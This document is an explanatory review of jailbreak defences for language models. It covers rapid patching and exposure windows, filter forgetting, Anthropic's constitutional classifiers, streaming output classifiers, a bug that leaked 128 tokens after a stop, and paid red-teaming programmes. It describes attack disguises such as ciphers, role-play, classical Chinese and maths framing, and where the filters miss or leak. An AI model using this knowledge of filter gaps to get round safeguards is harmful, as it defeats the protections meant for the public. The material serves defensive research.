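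The exposure window is the time from a jailbreak's first use to the moment the new filter is running:

exposure = time to notice + time to train and test + time to deploy

Dividing the exposure by the average time between new jailbreaks gives the share of time the service is vulnerable to at least one of them, provided the windows don't overlap. The table uses an assumed interval of 30 days between new universal jailbreaks. Training and testing take 2 hours 40 minutes, or about 0.1 days, the upper end of Anthropic's figures. The other times are invented.

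| Case | Time to notice | Train and test | Deploy | Exposure | Share of time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reports it quickly | 1 day | 0.1 days | 1 day | 2.1 days | 7% |
| It circulates for a few days | 3 days | 0.1 days | 2 days | 5.1 days | 17% |
| A small group keeps it secret | 21 days | 0.1 days | 2 days | 23.1 days | 77% |

Training is the shortest step in every case, so speeding it up would make almost no difference. A fixed update schedule could matter more. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that refreshes its stored knowledge of attacks at an interval the deployer chooses, such as weekly or monthly. If a jailbreak appears at a random time, the next update would come an average of three and a half days later on a weekly schedule and about 15 days later on a monthly one.

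In 2025, Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available no more than one day in every five to ten. The second row of the table falls within that range, but Anthropic's figure is a forecast and covers only public jailbreaks. The company thought it unlikely that an attacker would find or buy a secret one long before testers or other users discovered it. It also allowed that attacks that expose a basic flaw and require a new kind of defence could take weeks to months to fix.

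Whether a five-day gap is tolerable depends on what the attacker needs. In Anthropic's main threat model, a novice needs help for weeks or months, so a patch would interrupt the project. But the novice could ask many questions during the gap and keep the answers. The patch would then mainly block advice on later problems, such as a failed experiment.

Five days is a long time in cybersecurity, where one working exploit may be enough for an attack. Anthropic used a retrained classifier to close the gap that Amazon's researchers found in June 2026, but retraining can't undo an attack that has already happened. Peng and colleagues warn against relying on rapid response alone when a single answer could directly cause serious harm.

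### Months of updates

A filter has to keep blocking old attacks as it learns new ones. When neural networks train on new data, they often lose some of what they learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Peng and colleagues trained on all six families at once, and Anthropic reported results only for the later prompts, so neither test could detect this forgetting.

A filter gradually gets worse without updates. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data initially missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, but nine months later it missed 5.5%. They then retrained it every week, using its own classifications as labels for the new prompts. With false positives held at 0.1%, the fixed detector missed 4.2% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while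 the updated one missed 0.3%, and having people label every prompt instead did no better.

Self-labelling worked because jailbreaks changed slowly. The researchers drew most of the jailbreaks from a website where users shared and voted on them, so popular ones probably recurred often. They also assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector. When they started with only a week of human-labelled data, the self-labelled version missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the human-labelled one, at a false positive rate of 0.3%. Errors in a weak first detector can evidently carry over to later versions.

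Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, built a small filter that looks for prompts unlike its training data and updates itself on them. They tested it on ten kinds of jailbreak. Retraining all the filter's weights taught it the new attacks but left it with an F1 of 80% on ordinary prompts. Training a small set of added weights worked almost as well on the attacks and gave an F1 of 85% on ordinary prompts.

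Yang and colleagues' test doesn't establish their conclusion that the filter could also still detect earlier attacks after later updates. They updated one filter on the ten attacks in turn and scored it on each attack only right after the update for that attack. The updates also contained only harmful prompts, and the harmless test prompts were in ordinary language, so a filter that had learned to block anything strange-looking could have scored well.

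The best evidence on forgetting comes from a commercial filter. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, updated its guard model between April and June 2026. They followed six new threats, three of them jailbreak techniques and three of them subjects that the guard had not learned to block. The table shows F1 scores in the order of the updates:

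| Threat | Original filter | After its own update | After the sixth update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation that could cause injury | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

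After the sixth update, no score was more than about 0.6 points below its level when the filter first learned that threat. The score on classical Chinese had dropped by 1.4 points between updates, then mostly recovered. Sangfor avoided forgetting by training a new model each time on all the examples it had kept from earlier rounds. This takes more computation as examples accumulate, so the company kept only 50% to 70% of each new batch. Its release rule allows the score on an older threat to drop by up to five points from one version to the next. Such losses could add up over many updates, though they did not over these six.

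Ming and colleagues report false refusals for only two threats, and the rate fell for both. The updated filter flagged 1.7% of harmless role-play prompts, down from 66.9%, and 1.5% of harmless gambling prompts, down from 17.8%. Sangfor had trained the filter on harmless examples with the same style or subject as the harmful ones, such as advice on avoiding gambling. With a different balance of examples, the gambling rate fell only to 8.0%. Scores on six general safety tests mostly rose slightly, but Ming and colleagues give no false positive rate for customers' ordinary traffic.

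Each of Sangfor's updates took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours under the old manual process. But these times were measured from when staff began confirming a threat, and they needed at least 30 examples of it, compared with one in Peng and colleagues' experiment. If those examples came from customers, many harmful requests might already have got through.

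Over the two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a low-resource language because the models that generated the training data were weak in that language. Staff then took over. Sangfor kept human confirmation at the start of each update because an attacker might otherwise be able to corrupt the filter by sending misleading examples.

### Whether patching makes progress

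One objection is that attackers can always look for another jailbreak, so the developer never finishes patching. Peng and colleagues largely accept this, but they argue that a patch can shorten a jailbreak's useful life and, if it also blocks similar attacks, force the next attacker to find a more original one.

The studies support the first claim for attacks that someone notices. Sangfor needed about a day for each update, and Anthropic could train and test a new classifier in an afternoon. A jailbreak posted on a public forum is therefore unlikely to work for long against a developer that is watching. A secret jailbreak may last much longer, especially if its owner rarely uses it.

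There is less evidence that patches make new attacks harder to find. Sangfor's first five updates raised the filter's F1 on disguised mathematics from 58.0 to 68.7, before the filter had been trained on that threat. This suggests some general improvement, but the score was still far below the 97.0 the filter reached once it was trained on that threat. An extra stage of training in the fifth round improved the filter on all the threats it had already learned, but lowered its score on disguised mathematics from 73.2 to 68.7.

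None of these studies measured how long a skilled attacker needed to find a new jailbreak after each patch. The nearest evidence is Redwood Research's 2022 experiment, in which adversarial training roughly doubled the time that contractors needed to beat a filter. Peng and colleagues fixed their unseen variants in advance, and they warn that attackers who understand the update method might design attacks around it. The 93.6% reduction on unseen variants probably overstates the protection against determined attackers, because other defences did badly when Nasr and colleagues attacked them adaptively.

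The protection from rapid updates also depends on how hard the original filter is to break. If responding to each new universal jailbreak takes five days, a service would be exposed about 5% of the time if one appeared every 100 days, but almost constantly if one appeared every five days. Anthropic therefore combines detection and repeated updates with classifiers designed to make jailbreaks difficult to find.

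## Constitutional classifiers: training a filter from written rules, January 2025

OpenAI built its 2022 moderation model largely by searching its own traffic for harmful text and having people label it. This approach works better for insults than for chemical weapons, because few users ask about weapons, only specialists can judge the answers, and a developer needs the filter before the first serious attempt. In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues described an alternative, in which a language model writes the training examples from the developer's written rules, called a constitution.

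The team trained two generations of these filters. The prototype covered several kinds of weapon. Paid attackers tested it, and it refused far too many ordinary requests. The team built the improved filters from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they covered only chemical weapons.

### Two lists of rules

The constitution for the improved filters has a harmful list and a harmless list. The harmful list concerns chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts. It covers the stages of a weapons project, from acquiring and producing a chemical to preparing and delivering it, as well as ways around export controls and suppliers' checks on orders.

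The harmless list is much longer and has three groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Harmless chemistry | How soap is made, how water is purified, school laboratory procedures |
| Harmful requests outside chemistry | Running a Ponzi scheme, making a fake ID |
| Harmless requests outside chemistry | Making a sandwich, ordering a product online, scaling up farm production |

A Ponzi scheme is labeled harmless because this filter has only one subject, and the main model has to refuse requests about fraud itself. Without such examples, the filter might learn to block anything that sounds criminal. Some entries in the third group use words from the harmful list, such as "purification" of natural gas and "release systems" for a computer program, presumably to teach the filter that these words are not dangerous in themselves.

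### From one rule to labelled examples

One rule on the harmless list is "Explaining the chemistry of soap and detergent production". The table follows it through the process, with invented examples:

| Step | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Write prompts | A helpful-only model writes prompts that fit the rule | Why do soap makers add lye to water slowly? |
| Write responses | The helpful-only model answers them | An explanation of the heat that lye gives off |
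| Remove refusals | Another model finds and discards accidental refusals | A reply that declines to discuss lye |
| Add variety | Software and models translate, paraphrase or otherwise alter the text | The same question in Portuguese, or put to a chatbot that has been told to act as a tutor |
| Label | The prompt and response take their label from the rule | Harmless |

Rules that describe harmful content go through the same process and produce examples labelled harmful. Because the labels come from the rules, no chemist has to read every example. But if the model writes an example that doesn't fit the rule, the label may be wrong.

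The process needs a helpful-only model, one trained to be helpful but not to refuse, because an ordinary chatbot would refuse to write many of the harmful examples. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026), which describes open-source software for generating similar data, warns that when developers simply ask a model for unsafe examples, the results reflect that model's own safety training and not the policy the developers want to enforce. It also warns that many of these examples are harmless and that training on them leads to over-refusal.

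Even helpful-only models sometimes refuse. If those refusals stayed in the training data labeled as harmful answers, the output classifier could learn to flag them. Refusals can also be hard to find. *HaloGuard 1.0*, which describes a later filter, reports that a model refused in Swahili to translate a prompt. The software checked only for English refusal phrases, so it stored the refusal as a harmless prompt.

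The alterations in the fourth step include known jailbreak techniques, alone or in combination. They train the filter on disguises that attackers are likely to use.

Sharma and colleagues also used automated red teaming, in which a model invents attacks. The model read descriptions of known techniques, outlined a conversation and then filled in the outline. Many of the attacks that seemed to succeed had drifted from the original question, and training on them made the filter worse. The researchers therefore kept an attack only if the answer it produced largely matched a helpful-only model's answer to the original question. They balanced these attacks with a similar number of harmless questions about dangerous topics, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons.

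Material from automated red teaming made up less than 2% of the training data when the team used it. The team left it out when training the improved filters because its harmless questions were so close to the forbidden categories that they blurred the distinction between harmless and forbidden. The paper's main automated results come from filters trained without this material.

The last part of the training data was a pool of ordinary harmless prompts and responses, which Anthropic collected from contractors, not users. The researchers then fine-tuned Haiku on all the data. They trained the input classifier to complete a sentence stating whether the dialogue was harmful, and the output classifier to give a running score so that it could stop a response partway.

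The filters worked best when they started from a version of Haiku that had only learned to predict text. Starting from the finished chatbot or a helpful-only version gave worse results. The researchers suggest that the chatbot had already learned a different idea of harm, for example that any discussion of explosives is dangerous, and that this interfered with the narrower rules.

### Why the harmless list matters

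Training the filter on examples generated from the harmless list, in addition to the harmful list and a pool of ordinary conversations, improved robustness by more than 40%. Sharma and colleagues tested this by removing those examples and keeping the contractors' data.

Harmless training examples help a filter catch attacks because they let the developer set a lower threshold for blocking. A filter trained on little harmless chemistry will give high scores to many innocent questions, so the developer has to raise the threshold to keep false refusals within a fixed limit, and more jailbreaks get through.

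Removing any one of the three groups on the list made the filters worse, especially the output classifier. In early experiments, the team also reduced false refusals by finding harmless subjects that the filter blocked too often, adding them to the list and retraining.

An early version of HaloGuard lacked this balance because its developers had translated only the harmful prompts into other languages. The filter learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and it rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly harmful.

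### Thresholds and the automated test

Either the input or the output classifier can block an exchange, so their false refusals add up. Sharma and colleagues therefore chose the two thresholds together. In addition to the limit on ordinary multi-turn conversations, they required that the classifiers together block no more than 5% of single questions from WildChat and raise the refusal rate on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, by no more than five percentage points.

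The jailbreak test used ten questions about chemical weapons. The researchers disguised them by combining published techniques, new ones from their own testers, and changes to the text such as translation and ciphers. They removed any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, since prompts that fail even without safeguards would make any defence look effective. The main test had 5,681 attempts, all using disguises that the team had left out of the training data.

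With only its refusal training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 86% of these attempts. With the two filters, fewer than 5% of the 5,681 attempts succeeded, so the filters may have missed up to about 280. No single disguise got answers to all ten questions, which suggests that none was a universal jailbreak.

The 86% is compatible with the success rate of about 14% against refusal training in the sample from the team's testing programme, because the two tests used different kinds of prompts. People wrote the prompts in the earlier sample, often changing the meaning of the question to get past the filter, and only 16% succeeded even against a helpful-only model. The automated test excluded prompts that didn't work on such a model.

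The 0.38-point rise in refusals came from a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. If the filters caused all the extra refusals, this result is consistent with a true increase of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points.

Nearly all of the 23.7% increase in computing cost came from reading input. In a sample of Claude.ai traffic, the average exchange had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output. The filters had to read nearly everything the main model read, and were affordable mainly because Haiku costs much less per token than Sonnet. Filters as large as the main model would have nearly doubled the cost. The 2026 successor, described in Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, adds about 1%.

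A developer could avoid training a filter by telling a capable model what to look for. Sharma and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a filter in three ways: with instructions alone, with instructions to reason before answering, and with instructions plus 32 labelled examples. The trained filters, which used the smaller Haiku model, blocked more jailbreaks, added fewer refusals and cost less than any of the three. Reasoning was expensive because the model wrote more than 200 tokens for each verdict. Adding examples generally helped, but each one made the prompt longer.

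### Larger filters and more data

The researchers then varied the filter's size, the amount of training data and the number of ways in which they altered the examples. In each case, they measured how many jailbreaks the filter caught at a fixed rate of false positives:

| What varied | What stayed fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model size, with five sizes | Amount of data and training settings | Larger filters caught more |
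| Amount of data | The model, Claude 3.5 Haiku | More data helped substantially |
| Number of kinds of alteration | The model, with a quarter of the usual data | More kinds generally helped |

Larger input classifiers also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar disguises. Accuracy on these matters more than accuracy on familiar ones because attackers can choose which disguises to try.

A larger filter costs more on every request, while extra training data and alterations are mainly a one-time expense. A developer who can't afford a larger filter may still be able to improve a small one. The experiment on alterations used only a quarter of the data, so their benefit might be smaller for a filter trained on the full set.

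The output classifiers unexpectedly did better on the unfamiliar attacks than on the familiar ones. The researchers offer two explanations. The disguises were new to the input classifier, but the output classifier sees only the answer, which may look much like the answers in its training data. Some of the new disguises also seemed to confuse the main model, and its clumsy answers may have looked more suspicious. That would help detection, but a more capable model might handle the same disguises without producing clumsy answers.

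### The cost to chemists

An average over all Claude.ai users understates the effect on people who ask about chemistry. Sharma and colleagues selected 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat. The unguarded model refused 3.6% of them, and the filters blocked another 3.4%, nearly doubling refusals.

The filters wrongly flagged advanced questions more often. They flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad academic test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level science test. A chemistry researcher could find such a filter hard to work with, even though most Claude.ai users would never notice it.

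The researchers attribute the false alarms to the filters' limited understanding of chemistry, and found that larger filters generally raised fewer. But they compared sizes at a setting where every filter had a robustness of only 20%, so the benefit might differ at the much stricter settings a developer would use.

The constitution may also be part of the cause. The harmless chemistry it lists includes household products, industrial processes and high-school experiments, but little that resembles a graduate examination. The filters may therefore have been trained on too few examples of difficult but harmless chemistry. If so, adding such examples would take less computation than using a larger filter. After its experiment with rapid updates, Anthropic proposed the same kind of remedy for false alarms on advanced biology.

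### How far to trust the test

The test was harder than many earlier ones because it held back some disguises and included attacks designed to get past classifiers. But its 5,681 attempts were variations on only ten questions, and the researchers built nearly all of them by combining a limited set of parts. They fixed the attempts in advance, so no attacker could study a failure and try something else. When Nasr and colleagues later let attackers do this, several defences with attack success rates near zero failed. The result of under 5% therefore measures protection against a variety of known tricks, and is weaker evidence of protection against a patient attacker.

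Language models also did the grading. For each question, a model collected the main technical points from five helpful-only answers into a marking scheme. Another model first rewrote any encoded or translated answer in plain English, and a grader then counted how many topics it covered. The minimum for a successful jailbreak was:

topics required = max(2, α/4 rounded up)

α is the average number of topics that a helpful-only answer covers. If α is 12, an answer needs to cover three topics. A final model must also classify the response as answering the original question.

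This threshold is low, so the test probably counts some answers as successful attacks even though they would be of little use to an attacker. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that such marking schemes can credit general knowledge as practical help. Errors could also favour the filters, because a grading model that failed to decode a disguised answer might record a successful attack as a failure.

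Anthropic wrote the rules, generated the training data, designed the attacks and graded the results, so if it failed to anticipate a kind of attack, both the filter and the test could miss it. The team also used its own jailbreak collection to choose the thresholds, although adjusting just two numbers leaves little room to fit the filters to that collection. These weaknesses don't suggest that the drop in successful attacks from 86% to under 5% is illusory, since the testing would have to be very bad to account for most of it. But they make the exact figure a poor guide to how often a real attacker would succeed.

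### Later filters trained from written policies

Anthropic has not released the weights of its classifiers, so outsiders can try the method but cannot inspect the original filters. HaloGuard, from the company Astroware AI, closely imitates the method but screens only prompts. Its constitution divides 46 policies into 2,940 subcategories, which the developers used to generate about 1.26 million examples in 46 languages.

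HaloGuard pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one that shares much of its vocabulary. Both go through the same disguises, including role-play and encoding, so that the filter cannot treat a disguise as proof of harm. The HaloGuard paper criticises Anthropic's filters for using a single pool of harmless data. This is a little unfair, because Anthropic's list separates harmless chemistry from other subjects, but HaloGuard's pairs are closer to the boundary between harmful and harmless requests.

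*HaloGuard 1.0* reports that the smaller version of its filter had an average F1 of 90.9 on seven public tests, compared with 87.0 for PolyGuard, the best rival. The developers used training data from the same collections as four of those tests, which may have given HaloGuard an advantage. On the other three tests, the two filters tied twice, and HaloGuard led by 83.7 to 74.1 on OpenAI's moderation set. The overlap in data therefore can't easily explain the whole lead, but the remaining evidence comes from that one test.

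It is unclear whether making HaloGuard larger reduced its false positive rate. The smaller version's rate was 4.3%, but the paper reports the larger version's rate as 3.5% in the abstract and 4.7% in the results table.

Developers who generate their own data also have to keep near-copies of the training examples out of the test. HaloGuard's developers kept each harmful prompt, its harmless counterpart and all their translations on the same side of the split between training and test data. *AdaGuard* went further and set aside 20 categories for testing before any training policies were written. This gives a better idea of how a filter will handle subjects it wasn't trained on.

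The method also works for rules that have nothing to do with weapons. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *BARRED*, trained small filters on policies such as never revealing an employee's GPS location. They checked the generated labels by having one model argue for each label before a panel of other models. If the panel didn't agree unanimously, the generator revised the example, and discarded it after too many failures. The table shows accuracy on test examples that people had selected or written:

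| Filter | Repeated messages | Employee privacy | Research plans | Health rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, told the policy | 52% | 70% | 52% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, after training | 96% | 87% | 93% | 89% |
| GPT-5-mini, told the policy | 94% | 87% | 92% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion) | 89% | 77% | 87% | 75% |

Training greatly improved the weak model. But GPT-5-mini, a stronger model that reasons before answering, scored within two points of the trained model on three of the four tasks without any such training. Each test had only 112 to 200 examples, so differences that small mean little. The case for training is therefore stronger on cost and speed than on accuracy, at least for simple policies.

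Written rules may work less well when the policy is complicated. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten leading general models and five guard models designed to read written policies, and found all of them far from reliable. They had particular difficulty when one rule depended on another or when the policy defined a new concept. Checking each rule separately helped, but it also increases the number of checks a filter has to run.

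## Stopping a response while it is being written

Chatbots usually show an answer as they write it, a few words at a time. If the service holds back the text until an output classifier has checked the whole answer, the user has to wait. Showing the text immediately avoids this delay, but the user may read several paragraphs before the classifier detects that the answer has become dangerous. The service can then delete the answer from the screen, but the user may have copied it, and a customer's software may have stored it. Some developers therefore use streaming classification, in which the classifier scores a response while the main model is still writing it.

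### Delay and leakage

A filter can check the finished answer, check each chunk as it is written, or score every token. If the filter checks chunks, the developer can hold each chunk back until it passes or show it immediately.

Suppose a model writes a 600-token answer at 50 tokens a second, and everything after the first 200 tokens is harmful. Each chunk has 32 tokens. Checking a chunk or the whole answer takes 0.1 seconds, enough time for the model to write five tokens, and scoring a single token takes 0.005 seconds. The last two columns show how many harmful tokens reach the user if the filter recognises the harm at the first harmful token, and if it does so only at the fortieth.

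| What the filter checks | Wait for the first text | Leaked if recognised at the 1st harmful token | Leaked if recognised at the 40th |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finished answer | 12.1 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| Chunks, held back | 0.74 seconds | 0 | 24 |
| Chunks, shown immediately | 0.02 seconds | 29 | 61 |
| Every token, held back | 0.025 seconds | 0 | 39 |

When the filter is slow to detect harm, holding back text in chunks lets less harmful text reach the user than scoring every token, because the filter processes text further ahead of what the user sees. Larger chunks would increase this lead but also make the user wait longer for the first text to appear.

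*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that holds back each sentence and checks it while the main model writes the next one. If checking a sentence takes less time than writing one, the user should notice only the initial delay.

Checking chunks with an ordinary guard model takes a lot of computation if the guard rereads the response from the beginning each time. In the example above, it would make 19 checks and read about 6,100 tokens to classify a 600-token answer. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares this method with a streaming version of Qwen3Guard, which keeps its calculations for earlier tokens and so processes each token only once. The streaming version's running time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the response, while that of repeated checks grew much faster.

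### Training on unfinished answers

Sharma and colleagues built Anthropic's output classifier by adding a small layer to a language model, so that it gives a score after every token. Each training response has one label, y, which is 1 if the whole response is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The classifier has to predict this label from every prefix of the response: the first token, the first two tokens, and so on. For a response of T tokens, training minimises this loss:

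L = λ × L_next + Σ BCE(y, p(T′)), summed over T′ = 1 to T

Here p(T′) is the classifier's estimate, after T′ tokens, of the probability that the whole response is harmful. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is −log p for a harmful response and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one, so confident mistakes produce the largest loss. L_next is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and λ sets its weight. The L_next term is a regulariser, which limits overfitting, presumably by making the network keep its general knowledge of language while it learns to classify.

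The simplest choice for p(T′) is the score at the latest token. But a low score later can't undo the service's decision to stop a response, so the outcome depends on the highest score so far, called the running maximum.

Suppose a harmless response has four tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the service stops a response when a score passes 0.5. It would wrongly stop this one at the second token. The classification loss on the individual scores is about 1.6. Replacing each score with the running maximum, the highest score so far, gives 0.1, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7 and raises the loss to about 3.7, so training penalizes the false spike more heavily. Sharma and colleagues found that using the running maximum improved performance.

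It can also make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token so far receives a correction. In the example, the classifier would learn nothing from its scores on the third and fourth tokens. The researchers therefore began with per-token scores and gradually moved to the running maximum:

p(T′) = (1 − ω) × score at T′ + ω × highest score up to T′

The weight ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Training at first corrects each token's score separately, and by the end it trains the classifier on the quantity that decides whether the service stops the response. Anthropic's later activation probes also smooth scores across neighbouring tokens, which reduces the effect of isolated spikes.

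To find out how much harmful text leaked before the stop, the researchers examined 10,000 responses to jailbreak attempts. The input and output classifiers together blocked 96.7% of them. For responses that only the output classifier had blocked, a language model judged whether the text up to the token that crossed the threshold was harmful. It judged 117 of these fragments harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts. Neither classifier blocked another 3.3%, so up to about 4.5% of attempts may have produced something harmful. The output classifier's own leak rate must be higher than 1.17%, because the 10,000 attempts include those that the input classifier stopped before the user saw any text.

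### Harmless openings

Most harmful responses begin with harmless words. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) points out that giving every prefix the label of the complete response marks words such as "I" and "The" as harmful whenever a harmful answer follows. This error partly averages out for very short openings, since the same words also begin many harmless answers. But a prefix of 30 tokens may appear only once in the training data, so the classifier has only one label to learn from, which may be misleading.

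Training only on finished answers can also make a classifier wrongly flag harmless responses that are still being written. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way. It wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless responses when it saw them whole and 37% when it judged them as they were written. Published guards can fail in the same way. In a test by Yu and colleagues that included the main model's reasoning, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 91.8 on finished responses, but it flagged 59% of the harmless ones at some point when it checked them sentence by sentence.

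Li and colleagues' own filter, the Streaming Content Monitor, is trained on labels for individual words. A language model labelled each sentence in about 29,000 responses. In the harmful sentences, software then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and the other words as harmless. These word labels are crude, since a harmful sentence can contain innocent nouns, but the 7-billion-parameter version of the monitor flagged only 2.3% of harmless responses. During training, the monitor also judged each complete response, and an extra loss term penalised it for classifying a response as harmful without marking any of its tokens as harmful.

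The monitor stops a response once it has flagged k tokens, a number the developer chooses. Raising k increased precision from about 84% to 98% but reduced recall from about 99% to 91%. Li and colleagues suggest a low k for children's services and a higher one for customer service, where false alarms would annoy users. They also wrongly list Anthropic's classifiers among those that need a complete response; Sharma and colleagues had designed them to score every token.

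The developers of Qwen3Guard's streaming version tried to find the exact token at which each training response became unsafe. They had several models continue the response from each token, and then applied two tests:

1. Did an ordinary Qwen3Guard model rate at least 85% of the completed responses as unsafe or controversial?
2. Did a large language model consider the text so far unsafe, without guessing what would come next?

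Tokens counted as safe until one passed both tests. That token and all later ones received the label of the whole response. The second test is necessary because some models continue a risky conversation harmfully even when the text so far is harmless. In use, the guard flags a response only after two consecutive suspicious tokens, so one stray score can't stop the response.

Kavumba and colleagues dispense with the boundary. Their guard, StreamGuard, estimates how harmful the rest of the response is likely to be. For each chosen prefix of a training response, four language models write four continuations each, and an existing guard scores the 16 results from 0 to 1. The training target is the average:

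target = (1/16) × Σ score(prefix + continuation)

If 12 of the 16 continuations scored 1 and the rest scored 0, the target would be 0.75. The target is therefore low after a common opening word, even if the original response became harmful, and high after an opening that introduces instructions for a bomb, even before any instructions appear. Using the highest of the 16 scores instead of the average made StreamGuard stop harmful responses earlier, but on a test of tricky cases it also increased the share of harmless responses flagged from 4.5% to 6.8%.

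Generating 16 continuations for many prefixes takes a lot of compute, and some other methods avoid it. *Kelp* (2025) describes a small add-on trained on whole-response labels, using a loss based on the assumption that a response starts harmless and becomes harmful later. *NExT-Guard* (2026) reports that the internal activations of existing guard models contain usable warning signs. Its method picks out the signals that differ between safe and unsafe examples and tracks them token by token, with no further training.

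Whatever labelling method is used, a streaming guard can check only the text written so far. *FreoStream* (2026) argues that these guards therefore tend to block sensitive but harmless answers and protect less well against jailbreaks.

### How early the filters stop

The table gives the main results for four streaming guards. Only the two in the middle rows can be compared directly, because the others were evaluated on different tests.

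| Guard | What triggers a stop | F1 | How early it stops harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) | k harmful tokens | 96 to 98, averaged over harmful and harmless responses | After 18% of the response on average |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming version in strict mode (8 billion) | Two suspicious tokens in a row | 80.4 | By the end of the first unsafe sentence in 89.9% of cases, never in 7.9% |
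| StreamGuard (8 billion) | Two suspicious tokens in a row | 81.9 | By the end of the first unsafe sentence in 92.6% of cases, never in 4.9% |
| SentGuard (4 billion) | One unsafe sentence | 88.7 on finished responses | Within two sentences in 90.5% of cases |

Qwen3Guard is somewhat less accurate when it checks a response as it is being written. Its largest streaming version averaged 81.1 on English responses, compared with 83.9 for the version that reads finished answers, counting each version's better mode on each test. Speed is less of a problem. The guards that Kavumba and colleagues timed took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision. An 8-billion-parameter chatbot took slightly longer than the slowest guard to write one token, and about four times as long as the fastest.

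SentGuard's advantage is clearest on WildGuard's test set, where it caught 89% of harmful responses within two sentences, compared with 53% for the streaming Qwen3Guard. The two flagged similar shares of harmless responses (4.5% and 4.0%). Across five tests, SentGuard's false positive rate averaged 7.4%, but it reached 15% on one. At that rate, a service would stop about one in seven harmless answers partway, which would be very irritating for users.

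These results are weaker evidence about responses that turn harmful late, because all four guards receive the user's prompt, which can indicate whether the response will be harmful. In Li and colleagues' data, 99% of the harmful responses answered harmful prompts, compared with 37% of the harmless responses. The monitor stopped about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens, possibly in part because the prompts were suspicious. Stopping them early is useful protection, but it doesn't show that the monitor would detect a harmless conversation becoming dangerous.

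The test behind the two middle rows has a similar limitation. The first sentence is unsafe in 91% of its 813 unsafe responses, so a guard can do well by reacting to the opening. The deadline of "by the end of the sentence" is also generous, because the user may already have read most of the sentence by then.

Reasoning models are harder to monitor because they write long, informal notes before answering. On 569 responses with such notes, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in only about 67% of them. The delay matters less if the service keeps the notes hidden.

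A service that holds text back can also discard the unsafe part and have the model try again. Qwen3Guard's developers tested this with a 40-token buffer and up to five retries. On a set of mostly harmful prompts, the share of responses that another model rated safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. The average added wait was 70 tokens, or 1.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second. When the model reasoned before answering, the share rose from 43.8% to 72.0%, with an average added wait of 101 tokens.

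### The 128-token fault

Even when a classifier flags a response in time, users can still receive harmful text if the service is too slow to stop the response. In 2024, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks in a prototype of its guarded system, and one report seemed to describe a successful attack. Sharma and colleagues investigated and found that a software error had let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response. That is roughly 100 English words, enough for several steps of a procedure.

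The researchers' later leak test could not have detected this kind of fault, because they cut saved responses at the token where the score crossed the threshold, as if the service stopped exactly there. Kavumba and colleagues also simulated streaming to test their guard. Such tests measure how quickly a classifier recognises harm, but a developer also needs to send requests through the live service and compare the last token that arrives with the one that triggered the stop. Changes to the software that delivers the text could bring the fault back, so it makes sense to repeat this check after each change, even if the classifier is the same.

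## Paying people to break guarded systems, 2024 to 2026

A fixed set of test prompts can't show how a filter holds up against someone who keeps trying new ideas, so a company can pay people to attack the filter. Software companies have long paid outsiders who report security flaws, an arrangement called a bug bounty. In August 2024, Anthropic announced in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* that it was extending the practice to universal jailbreaks. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company then had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output.

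### The HackerOne programme

Anthropic worked with HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405 of them, including professors, experienced testers of language models and motivated newcomers. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked at least three.

The testers had two months to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was protected by a prototype of the constitutional classifiers. Anthropic told them how the system was built and gave them ten questions about CBRN weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak report, depending on how many of the questions the report answered. For most of the programme, testers could submit a report, learn which of their answers had passed, and try once more.

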